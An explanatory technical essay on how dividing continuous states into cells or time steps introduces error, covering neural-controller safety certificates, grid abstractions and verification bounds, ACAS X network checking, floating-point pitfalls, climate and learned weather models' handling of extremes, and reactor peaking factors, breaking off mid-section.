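When a neural network chooses the inputs, developers can train a second network to act as a *barrier certificate*, a function that is positive in every unsafe state and never rises above zero along the system's path. The theorem in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) covers only the states at whole-numbered time steps, so a certified network could still drive the car through the obstacle between two steps.

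The same work assumes that the system's dynamics, the controller and the certificate all have Lipschitz constants, so an engineer could in principle add a margin to cover the time between steps. But constants small enough to be useful are hard to find. The simplest bound for a network is the product of the bounds for its layers. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, even if the network as a whole never enlarges a difference that much. The margin grows in proportion to this bound.

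*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) aims for a continuous-time guarantee from the start. It trains a certificate on a limited number of sampled trajectories, which approximate the complete ones, and bounds the difference in safety between the two. The guarantee is statistical. With high confidence, the certificate will hold for most new trajectories, but a rare one could still be unsafe.

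### When a bound is wrong

A margin based on a wrong bound fails without warning. The engineer in the first example enlarged the obstacle for a top speed of 30 meters per second. At 31, the car can clip a corner between checks. Above 40, it can drive straight through the enlarged obstacle, which is only 4 meters thick, and still be outside it at every check. A late check is just as dangerous, since a car at 30 meters per second covers 4.5 meters in 0.15 seconds.

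The bound must also account for everything else that moves. If the obstacle is another car approaching at 30 meters per second, the closing speed is 60 meters per second and the margin has to be 3 meters. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) derives safety conditions for groups that include hostile agents.

Disturbances and measurement errors add to the uncertainty about a system's state between checks. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023) simulated a robot that had to stay at least 5 meters from a point. Its position readings were off by up to 0.5 meters in each direction, and a disturbance pushed it by up to 0.3 meters per second. A standard barrier controller that ignored both let the robot come closer than 5 meters, while a controller with margins for them kept it outside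 that limit in all 100 runs.

The extra safety took up a lot of space. The average result corresponds to a closest approach of about 7.7 meters, compared with 5.1 meters for the standard controller in a simulation without errors. Faster sampling would hardly have helped, because nearly all of the margin covered the disturbance and the measurement errors. In calculations by Oruganti and colleagues, cutting the sampling interval from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds reduced the margin only from 34.8 to 32.0.

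Some errors have no upper bound. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment*, apply a Lipschitz margin to highway driving, where a car has only noisy estimates of other vehicles' positions and velocities. They assume normally distributed errors, so no finite margin covers every case. Their controller instead keeps the car safe from each nearby vehicle with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ during each time step. The combined guarantee weakens with every step, as it does for a model that may be wrong at each step. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value in their illustration, it falls to about 35% after ten steps. Guaranteeing 99% over a thousand steps would require an $\alpha$ of about one in 100,000.

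## How much error comes from dividing a continuous state into cells?

Positions, speeds and temperatures are continuous, but a verifier that checks states one by one needs a finite list of states. Engineers usually make this list by dividing the possible values into grid cells. They must then choose rules for how the model moves between cells, and these rules determine whether the model can miss a failure or will exaggerate the risk.

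### A tank that never fills

Suppose a water tank overflows when its level reaches 4 meters. Each hour, the level has a 50% chance of rising by 0.4 meters and otherwise stays the same. An engineer who records the level in cells one meter wide knows only that it is now between 2 and 3 meters, and wants to know how likely the tank is to overflow within four hours.

A *representative-point model* uses one level to stand for each cell, usually the center, which here is 2.5 meters. A rise takes the level to 2.9 meters, which is still in the same cell, so the model resets it to 2.5. This happens after every rise, so the modeled tank never overflows, however long the model runs. A real tank that starts at 2.5 meters overflows after four rises, which has a 1/16 chance of happening within four hours and about an 83% chance within ten.

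A *covering model* tracks every level the tank could have. After one rise, the level is between 2.4 and 3.4 meters. This range overlaps the next cell up, so the model moves to that cell as the worst case. One more rise from there gives a level between 3.4 and 4.4 meters, which may overflow the tank. Two rises are therefore enough for an overflow in this model, which gives a probability of 11/16, or 69%. The true probability is zero if the tank starts at exactly 2 meters and 5/16, or 31%, if it starts just below 3.

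Smaller cells make both models more accurate. The representative-point model loses the rises entirely only if its cells are wider than 0.8 meters. With 0.1-meter cells, the covering model is exact because a rise moves every level in one cell to the same new cell.

### A guaranteed upper bound

The covering model's answer was too high, but it was on the safe side. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this always holds for a covering model of their kind. If $s$ is a concrete state and $\hat s$ is the abstract state that contains it, then

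$$\Pr_s(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \Pr^{\max}_{\hat s}(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}).$$

The right-hand side is a maximum because the states in a cell may behave differently. Bacci and Parker study machines controlled by neural networks, which may choose different actions in different parts of a cell. They split each cell into pieces within which the action is constant, and let an imaginary opponent pick the piece at each step. The real system can't do worse than it would against the opponent's best strategy. They also count a cell as failed if any state in it has failed, which is the all-states-safe rule again.

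Their cells are boxes that don't have to line up with a fixed grid. For the tank, their method would follow the range from 2–3 meters to 2.4–3.4, then 2.8–3.8, then 3.2–4.2. An overflow now takes three rises, so the bound falls to 31%, which is the true risk at the worst starting level.

The number of boxes can grow quickly, however. Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, with a 20% chance that the machine would carry out each action twice. For only seven time steps, the pendulum's model had about 160,000 states and the cart's had about 75,000. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. After 50 rounds of splitting the riskiest starting boxes, the pendulum's model had 225,000 states, and the method had found more safe starting positions.

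### When merging states costs nothing

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when a modeler can merge states without any error. Their result, in the textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), concerns systems whose next state depends only on the current state and chance. Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability of moving from $x$ to $y$. The chain is *lumpable* into a given set of cells if, for every pair of cells $A$ and $B$,

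$$\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y)=\sum_{y\in B}P(x',y)\quad\text{for all } x,x'\in A.$$

For any two cells, every state in the first must have the same chance of moving to the second. For example, a water pump might have one of two designs. A pump of either design is new, worn or failed, and a failed pump stays failed.

| Design | Today | New tomorrow | Worn tomorrow | Failed tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
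| A | New | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| A | Worn | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| B | New | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| B | Worn | 0% | 80% | 20% |

For design A, a modeler can merge "new" and "worn" into "working". Every working pump has a 10% chance of failing by tomorrow, so the merged model gives the right probability of failure for each pump on every future day.

Design B isn't lumpable, because a new pump can't fail by tomorrow and a worn one has a 20% chance of failing. But suppose a city has equal numbers of new and worn pumps. A tenth of them fail on the first day, so the modeler gives "working" pumps a daily failure rate of 10%. This rate also predicts the correct expected number of citywide failures on every later day, because the working pumps remain half new and half worn. But a hospital that relies on a worn pump faces twice the predicted risk, and no comparison of the model with citywide failures would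 reveal this.

### A bound on the grid's error

Few continuous systems are exactly lumpable, but neighboring states often behave in nearly the same way. Alessandro Abate and colleagues used this similarity to bound the error of representative-point models. Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014) present *FAUST²*, software that builds such models to a chosen accuracy.

Let $t(s'\mid s)$ be the probability density of the next state $s'$ when the current state is $s$. Let $h$ be a Lipschitz constant for how this density changes with $s$. If no cell is wider than $\delta$ and the whole state space has volume $V$, then over $N$ steps

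$$|P_{\text{real}}-P_{\text{model}}| \;\le\; N\,h\,\delta\,V.$$

Replacing a state with its cell's representative point changes the density of each possible next state by at most $h\delta$. Integrated over all next states, the error is at most $h\delta V$ per step, or $Nh\delta V$ over $N$ steps. An engineer can add this bound to the failure probability computed with the cells to get a guaranteed upper limit on the continuous model's failure probability.

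This bound doesn't apply to the tank, because each rise is exactly 0.4 meters, so the next level has no density and $h$ has no finite value. More generally, less random noise makes the density steeper, and the bound grows without limit as the noise goes to zero, so it can be larger for an almost predictable machine than for an erratic one.

Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021) apply the formula to a heated room over 100 time steps in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. With cells only 0.005 °C wide, they get an error of at most 0.19. They seem to have set $V$ to 1, but the temperature should stay between 19 and 21 °C, so $V$ should be 2 and the bound about 0.39. Two related bounds for the best possible controller, which also account for dividing the heater's settings into cells, are 8.51 and 17.02. Lavaei and colleagues note that these are vacuous, since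 two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

A different kind of bound gives a much better guarantee for this room. Small differences in temperature shrink over time, and Lavaei and colleagues use this to show that the model stays within 0.5 °C of the real room for all 100 steps with a probability of at least 98%. If an engineer requires the model to stay between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the real room's chance of leaving the 19–21 °C range is at most 2 percentage points higher than the model's chance of leaving the narrower one. This only works for systems in which such differences shrink.

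### How many cells does a target error need?

To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the cells can be at most $\varepsilon/(NhV)$ wide. If each of $d$ variables runs from 0 to 1, the volume is 1 and the number of cells is

$$\left(\frac{Nh}{\varepsilon}\right)^d.$$

Take 100 steps, a target error of 0.01 and $h=1$. Each variable then needs 10,000 intervals.

| Variables | Cells | Transition probabilities to store |
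|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| 2 | $10^8$ | $10^{16}$ |
| 3 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| 6 | $10^{24}$ | $10^{48}$ |

Halving the error doubles the number of cells for one variable but multiplies it by 64 for six. (In practice $h$ also changes with the number of variables, so these figures only show the trend.)

The storage problem is less severe when each variable depends on only a few others. Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, divide each variable into intervals separately and store a small table for each. Suppose ten tanks form a chain, and each tank's next level depends only on its current level and that of the tank upstream. If each level is divided into 100 intervals, each table has at most $100^3$ entries, so the model needs about ten million numbers. A full table of transitions between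 cells would need $10^{40}$. In their experiments, explicit tables could handle fewer than half as many dimensions as this method. The method assumes that random disturbances affect each variable independently. A storm that fills several tanks at once would violate this assumption, and those tanks would have to share a larger table.

*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) extends grid methods to systems with unknown equations. It estimates both the transition probabilities and the Lipschitz constant from observed transitions, then uses the constant to choose the cell size. The method doesn't require knowing the shape of the noise. With $n$ observations of a system with $d$ variables, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data for one variable and 512 times as much for six. The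 guarantee is also asymptotic, so it holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. With a finite data set, the estimate could miss a small region where behavior changes abruptly, and the cells would then be too large.

*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) considers only paths that start from the centers of cells, but requires them to stay inside every limit by a margin of at least $r$. If $r$ is large enough, paths from anywhere else in the cell also respect the limits. The probabilities of moving between cells can be estimated from repeated simulations, which adds some sampling error.

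### Small cells where outcomes differ

In a uniform grid, most cells cover states where nothing dangerous can happen. Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate's software can instead start with large cells and divide only those with a large error bound. Katz, Julian and colleagues do something similar with a covering model of aircraft collision avoidance in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021).

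Their example is loosely based on ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table. Neural networks can approximate that table in about a thousandth of the storage, but then someone has to verify them. Katz and colleagues wanted to bound the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

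Their method first finds every kind of advice the network could give within each cell. If there is more than one, they assume it gives the worst one. For each way the aircraft might then accelerate, they find all the cells it could reach within a second and assign that acceleration's whole probability to the most dangerous cell. The tank's covering model did the same when it moved up a full cell after a rise of 0.4 meters. These exaggerations build up over 40 seconds.

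The method splits a cell when the possible next cells differ too much in risk. If one possible next cell has a collision probability of 0.13 and another has 0.03, the spread is 0.10, which exceeds a threshold of 0.005, so the cell would be split. The method also splits cells in which different advice would lead to very different risks. It was first tried on a simplified problem in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second.

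| Splitting rule | Cells | Upper bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Split only where the advice varies | 340,000 | 100% |
| Also split if next cells differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 100% |
| Also split if next cells differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 37.2% |
| Also split if next cells differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 3.05% |
| Also split if risks under different advice differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 2.68% |

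A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells, about twenty times as many. The bound holds for any threshold, because the model still covers every state in a cell it doesn't split, but a badly chosen threshold can make the bound useless, as in the first two rows.

On the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 6.05%. This applies to encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, not to every flight. It is the figure for the worst cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast and the intruding aircraft is about 660 feet below. When both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 4.73%. The model pessimistically assumes that pilots accelerate in the opposite direction to the advice 20% of the time. Early in the project, the method also exposed an error in how the networks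 had been generated, which Katz and colleagues say could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Checking the ACAS X tables without a grid

Katz and colleagues also estimated the risk of using the lookup table. They calculated probabilities at the table's entries and interpolated between them, which could miss a dangerous state between two entries. The result is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound, unlike their figure for the networks.

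Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues avoided this problem by reasoning about continuous motion. In work published from 2015 onward, they proved at which relative positions and speeds each piece of advice is safe, and compared the results with the advice ACAS X gave. The version they examined sometimes gave advice that conflicted with their safety theorem.

Such a conflict doesn't mean that the aircraft would collide. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that the proofs rest on assumptions about things like the pilot's reaction time, and that the simplest version counts advice as safe only if the pilot will never need further advice. ACAS X may correct its advice a few seconds later. An engineer can still examine each conflict, including those at states that a grid would have skipped.

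In the continuous approach, the most natural definition of safe advice refers to every future moment. This makes it easy to understand and to use in a proof but too slow to check on board an aircraft, so the team also wrote a second formula for the same property. Automated solvers like those used to verify neural networks are of limited help here. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that they can't handle continuous motion and need regions with straight edges, whereas the regions that matter for ACAS X are curved.

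### Rounding is also a grid

Proofs about continuous states are usually applied to computers, which can store only some numbers. The common single-precision format keeps about seven significant digits, so the gaps between the numbers it can store are smallest near zero and widen as the numbers get larger. Between 16,777,216 and twice that value, it can store only even whole numbers.

Suppose a neural network should sound an alarm when its output is above 0.5. One layer adds 16,777,216 to a signal and the next layer subtracts it. If the signal is 1, the output is 1 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can prove that the alarm will sound. But a computer using single precision can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. The subtraction then gives 0, so the alarm doesn't sound.

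In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network that used this kind of cancellation to fool a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that a verifier can also be wrong about ordinary image classifiers, not built to deceive. They found images for which the verifier had "proved" that no small change could alter the classifier's answer, and then found small changes that did. The images lay very close to the boundary of what the verifier could prove, where a tiny rounding error is enough to change the result.

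A verifier can prevent such failures by handling rounding the way a covering model handles cells. It computes a range for each number, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. In the alarm example, the sum lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This range includes values below 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the alarm will sound. The range also has to allow for the order in which the computer does the arithmetic. If the computer subtracted the large number from itself before adding the signal, the output would be 1.

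## How do climate models represent what happens inside a grid cell?

A climate model also divides a continuous state into cells, but it keeps only the average of each quantity in a cell and calculates the weather from those averages. Cells in typical global models are about 100 km wide. One cell can contain a city and a mountain range, or thousands of clouds less than a kilometer across, but the model has only one temperature, humidity and wind for the whole cell at each height.

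### Why averages need an extra term

The equations for moving air hold at every point but not for averages, because they multiply quantities together and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages.

Let $w$ be the upward speed of the air and $q$ the amount of water vapor in each kilogram of it. Their product measures how much vapor the air carries upward. Now write each quantity as its cell mean plus a deviation, so that $w=\bar w+w'$ and $q=\bar q+q'$. The deviations average to zero, which removes two of the four terms in the averaged product and leaves

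$$\overline{wq}=\bar w\,\bar q+\overline{w'q'}.$$

Suppose half the air in a cell rises at 1 meter per second and holds 12 grams of vapor per kilogram, while the other half sinks at the same speed and holds 8 grams. The mean vertical speed is zero, so a model that used only the averages would calculate no vapor transport. But the air carries vapor upward at a rate of $(12-8)/2=2$, all of which is in the term $\overline{w'q'}$.

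The averages don't determine this term. If the rising half were the dry half, the averages would be the same but the term would be $-2$. Modelers could write another equation for how the term changes over time, but that equation contains averages of products of three deviations, the equation for those contains products of four, and so on, a difficulty known as the *closure problem*.

Modelers end the chain with a *parameterization*, a formula that estimates unresolved effects from resolved quantities. A simple one treats the mixing like diffusion:

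$$\overline{w'q'}\approx-K\,\frac{\partial\bar q}{\partial z},$$

where $z$ is height and $K$ sets how strongly the air mixes. Vapor then moves from moist layers to drier ones. That is reasonable for small eddies, but a thunderstorm can lift vapor through ten kilometers of air in one plume, so coarse models have separate formulas for deep convection.

A parameterization usually gives only one value for $\overline{w'q'}$, so it estimates the weather but does not bound it. A sound abstraction would have to keep every value that $\overline{w'q'}$ could take.

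### Flooding in part of a cell

Suppose that floods begin when rain exceeds 50 mm per hour, and that a cell averages 20. If a quarter of the cell receives 80 mm and the rest receives none, the average is still 20, but a quarter of the cell floods. The average alone guarantees only that at most $20/50$, or 40%, of the cell can reach the threshold, by Markov's inequality. To estimate the actual fraction, a modeler has to assume something about how the rain varies within the cell.

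Climate modelers have long done this for clouds. A cloud forms where the air contains more water than it can hold as vapor, and parts of a cell can reach that point while the average is still below it. One simple scheme assumes that the water content is spread evenly between $\bar q-\Delta$ and $\bar q+\Delta$. If the air can hold $q_s$, the cloudy fraction of the cell is

$$C=\frac{\bar q+\Delta-q_s}{2\Delta},$$

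or 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. With a mean of 9.5 grams per kilogram, a limit of 10 and $\Delta=1$, a quarter of the cell is cloudy. A model that used only the mean would have a clear sky until the mean reached 10, and then complete cloud cover.

The same approach works for the flood. If the model estimates that a quarter of the cell is wet and assumes that rain falls evenly there, it gets 80 mm in the wet part and correctly concludes that 25% of the cell floods. If it instead assumes that rainfall within the wet part follows an exponential distribution, with many light showers and a few heavy ones, the flooded share is $0.25\,e^{-50/80}$, or 13%. Both assumptions have the same average rainfall and the same wet area, but only the second estimate would meet a specification that allowed flooding in at most 15% of a cell. Under either assumption, the model can't determine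 whether a particular town is in the flooded part.

### Random draws

A conventional parameterization produces the same output whenever the cell averages are the same. This works well if a cell contains hundreds of small clouds whose differences cancel out, but less well if it contains one or two storms. A *stochastic parameterization* picks its output at random from a range of plausible values. For example, if the flooded region were divided into four smaller cells, each could receive 80 mm with a probability of one quarter and otherwise stay dry. The expected rainfall would still be 20 mm, but some simulations would contain floods.

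The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used random perturbations of this kind since 1998. It runs an *ensemble* of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Until November 2024, it also applied random multipliers to the changes that its parameterizations produced. Since then, it has instead randomly varied uncertain numbers inside the parameterizations. The forecasts should then differ from one another about as much as they differ from the real weather.

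Under the older scheme, the ensemble's forecasts differed too little from one another. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined ECMWF's forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. At short lead times, the ensemble's spread was only 65% to 70% of what it should have been, given the size of its errors. The ensemble predicted too few extremes, and the shortfall was worst for record heat, which happened about 1.5 times as often as forecast.

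### Running a finer model

Modelers can also make the cells smaller. In *A global perspective on the spatial representation of climate extremes*, Brunner, Poschlod and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost at the usual cell size. They took simulations of 2021–2049 from two global models with cells about 10 km wide and averaged the output into cells about 100 km wide, each covering 64 of the small ones.

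In some places the hottest temperature of the year differed by more than 10 °C between the two grids. The largest differences were in mountains, on coasts and along lakes and large rivers, where many people live. On land, hot extremes mostly looked milder on the coarse grid. For rain, the grids began to differ at about 25 mm per day, and the coarse one had fewer days of very heavy rain. Brunner and colleagues averaged existing output over large cells instead of rerunning the models with them, so these figures show only the detail lost by averaging. A coarse model would also have errors from its parameterizations.

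*Downscaling* adds detail to a coarse simulation. In dynamical downscaling, a regional model with small cells takes the weather at its edges from a coarser model. *The first multi-model ensemble of regional climate simulations at kilometer-scale resolution* (Ban, Caillaud and colleagues, 2021) compared 23 such simulations of the region around the Alps over ten years. Models with 12 km cells underestimated heavy hourly summer rain by about 40% on average. With 3 km cells, the average error was about 3%.

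Part of this improvement came from switching off the formula for deep convection, because 3 km cells are small enough to simulate large storms directly. The 3% is an average over models, whose errors can partly cancel. The regional models also took the conditions at their edges from a reconstruction of past weather. In a projection of the future climate, those conditions would come from a global model and include its errors.

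Statistical downscaling instead learns how local weather relates to coarse averages. This takes much less computation, but the relation may change as the climate warms. *Investigating the Robustness of Extreme Precipitation Super-Resolution Across Climates* (2025) therefore tests one such method on a simulated warmer climate, in which past weather patterns recur at higher temperatures. It also shows that the distribution of extreme rainfall in Switzerland narrows as the cells get larger.

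Global models can now run with kilometer-scale cells. Most such simulations cover one to ten years, but *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) presents one that covers a century with cells 2.6 km wide. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows eightfold. Going from 100 km to 2.6 km multiplies the computation by about 57,000. Even 2.6 km cells are wider than an ordinary cumulus cloud, so models still need parameterizations for small clouds and turbulence.

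Modelers can use less computing time by running a fine model for a short period and learning a parameterization from it. The fine model contains $w'$ and $q'$, so they can calculate $\overline{w'q'}$ for each large cell and train a neural network to predict it from the averages. In 2018 Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine did something similar with a model that ran a small cloud simulation inside every cell. Their network replaced the usual formulas in a global model of an ocean-covered planet. The simulation ran stably for years and came close to the detailed model's average climate and rainfall extremes. But the network did not generalize to a climate 4 °C warmer than the one it was trained on.

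### Refining the grid

Modelers test whether cells are small enough by rerunning the simulation with smaller ones and comparing the results. If the error is proportional to $h^p$, where $h$ is the width of a cell, each halving of $h$ changes the result by $2^p$ times less than the previous halving did. Suppose the first halving changes a mean temperature by 0.4 °C and the second changes it by 0.1 °C. The change shrank by a factor of four, so $p=2$, and the remaining error is about $0.1/(2^2-1)$, or 0.03 °C. This is only an estimate, unlike the error bounds that verifiers use, and it assumes that the error keeps shrinking at the same rate.

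Hohenegger, Kornblueh and colleagues (2020), in *Climate Statistics in Global Simulations of the Atmosphere*, ran a global model with cells from 80 km down to 2.5 km. They simulated convection directly on every grid, so the formulas stayed the same when the cell size changed. For nine of the basic climate statistics they examined, such as energy budgets and the position of the main tropical rain belt, even 80 km cells made no significant difference. For 18 of them, 10 km was enough. The amount of sunlight the planet absorbed kept changing down to 5 km, because smaller cells produced fewer low clouds over subtropical oceans.

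The extremes may still be changing after the mean has stopped changing. Suppose the flooded quarter of the earlier cell consists of four equal areas, one with 200 mm of rain per hour and three with 40 mm.

| Grid | Mean rain (mm per hour) | Wettest cell (mm per hour) | Area above 50 mm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 4 cells | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| 16 cells | 20 | 200 | 6% |

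The mean passes the test perfectly, but the maximum grows tenfold. The flooded area increases and then decreases, so a modeler who stopped at four cells would overestimate the extent of the flooding and underestimate its severity.

Ban and colleagues note that European climate modelers saw no clear benefit for seasonal averages when they reduced grid cells from 50 km to 12 km. Heavy hourly rain in summer was still about 40% too light at 12 km, so someone who looked only at the averages could have wrongly decided that 50 km was fine enough. A refinement test has to track the quantity that the specification limits, such as the heaviest hourly rain in ten years. The fine-grid result also needs checking against observations, since a model can converge on the wrong answer.

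### Why some learned models smooth out storms

Many recent weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather and contain no equations for how air behaves. The way developers train these models can cause them to miss extreme weather, even when their grid cells are small enough to represent it.

The early ones minimize *mean squared error*. If $Y$ is tomorrow's rain and $c$ is the forecast, the expected squared error is

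$$E[(Y-c)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(E[Y]-c)^2,$$

which is smallest when $c$ equals the mean of $Y$. Suppose a town has a 25% chance of 80 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry. A forecast of 20 mm has an expected squared error of 1,200, compared with 1,600 for a forecast of no rain and 4,800 for a forecast of 80 mm. The best forecast by this measure is an amount of rain that never falls. A grid cell averages over places, and this training averages over possible futures.

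The problem is worse for maps of storms, because a forecast that misplaces a storm is wrong both where the storm is and where the forecast puts it. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains how it leads models to weaken whatever they can't predict well. If the real pattern has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the real pattern, the squared error is $1+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma$, which is smallest when $\sigma=\rho$. So if the correlation is 0.6, a model gets the best score when its storms are 60% as strong as real ones.

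Misplacing a small feature produces more squared error than misplacing a large one by the same distance. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares a wave pattern that repeats 200 times around the Earth, about the scale of a storm system, with one that repeats five times. A 50 km displacement produces 1,600 times as much squared error for the smaller pattern by the paper's approximation, or about 1,300 times as much by its exact formula. Leaving the smaller pattern out entirely produces only about half as much error as misplacing it by 50 km.

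Newer models produce an ensemble instead, and some train on the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is what happened. The first term penalizes distance from the real weather, and the second rewards spread. Lower scores are better. In the town, an ensemble with 80 mm in a quarter of its members and no rain in the others has an expected score of 15. A single forecast of 20 mm scores 30 and a forecast of no rain scores 20, so the model no longer gains by smoothing the storm away.

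### Record-breaking heat

Researchers have disagreed in 2026 about whether learned models can forecast unprecedented weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which each give a single forecast, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. A record was any value more extreme than all those from 1979–2017 for the same place and calendar month. By that definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

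GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperatures better than HRES overall, but HRES predicted records better than all three learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

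Wessel and colleagues think much of this comes from how the models are compared. The learned models estimate the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome, which may overshoot. Evaluating only the days when a record was broken favors a forecast that often overshoots. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this and also tested cases in which the *forecast* exceeded the record. HRES still did better, which the learned models' smoothing alone doesn't obviously explain.

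Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles from two Google models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. When the models forecast the probability of a heat record three days ahead, the squared errors of the learned models were 21% and 24% lower than the physical ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Standard statistical corrections reduced that share to 9–16% for the physical ensemble, but it then predicted too many records.

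The results depend on which record of the weather the forecasts are compared with. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast, which contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. The physical ensemble predicted records three days ahead better than the learned models when compared with ERA5, but the learned models did better again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

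Even so, about half of the records at those stations were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles. These models have cells about 28 km wide, and a thermometer measures one point, so variation inside the cells probably accounts for some of the misses. A public warning system that relied on the ensemble's hottest member would have missed those records, even though the ensemble's range included most of the records on the grid.

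### Hurricanes

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a small ring around its center, which a coarse grid blurs. ECMWF's learned model AIFS has cells of about 28 km. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard version, which gives a single forecast, underestimated the strongest winds by almost 29 knots on average in the 2025 season. The team left AIFS unchanged and trained a second model to predict its errors from the storm's forecast track, strength and surroundings. This reduced the bias to about 2 knots.

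For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the typical error fell from about 70 knots to 23. That is a large error, and the corrected forecasts still underestimate the peak of some of these storms.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts a storm's strongest wind as a separate variable. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, explain that the grid is too coarse to show the storm's true maximum wind. They trained the model on global weather and on records of past cyclones, which list each storm's position, strongest wind and size. Predicting a storm's strength separately gave consistently better forecasts than inferring it from the grid.

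Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that an AI model's three-day forecasts of a cyclone's path, strength and size are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model's grid cells are about 28 km wide, and a smaller version with 111 km cells also performs well. Meteorologists had thought that accurate forecasts of strength needed much finer grids, and nobody yet fully understands why these models don't need them. The surrounding weather may contain more information about a storm's core than meteorologists had assumed.

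The model has continued to do well in live use. By September 2026, it had predicted that year's storm paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in early October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted it would hit southeastern Louisiana.

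An engineer can sometimes recover a hidden extreme without refining the whole grid, by making that extreme a separate variable and training the model on direct measurements of it. For hurricanes, those measurements come from nearly 5,000 past storms. The model's accuracy on those storms is strong evidence of its accuracy on similar ones, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the winds in the next storm.

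## How do reactor designers get from average power to the hottest point?

Reactor designers have long treated the hottest point in a core as a separate quantity, as hurricane modelers do with a storm's strongest wind. They can easily measure a reactor's total power, but fuel fails where it is hottest, and a core with modest total power can still contain a dangerously hot spot. So they multiply the average power by *peaking factors*, or *hot channel factors*, which specify how far above the average the worst place may be.

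The core of a pressurized water reactor contains tens of thousands of fuel rods, thin metal tubes filled with uranium dioxide pellets. The rods stand in bundles of a few hundred, called fuel assemblies, and water flows up between them to carry the heat away. In particular, designers have to prevent pellets from melting at the center and make sure the water keeps cooling each rod's surface properly.

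### The heat flux factor

The *heat flux factor*, $F_Q$, is the highest heat flux on any rod's surface divided by the core average. If all rods have the same diameter, it also equals the highest power per meter of rod divided by the core average.

Suppose a core produces 18 kilowatts per meter of rod on average and $F_Q$ is 2.5. The hottest point then produces $18\times2.5=45$ kW/m. If $F_Q$ were 5, the total power would be the same, but the hottest point would produce 90 kW/m.

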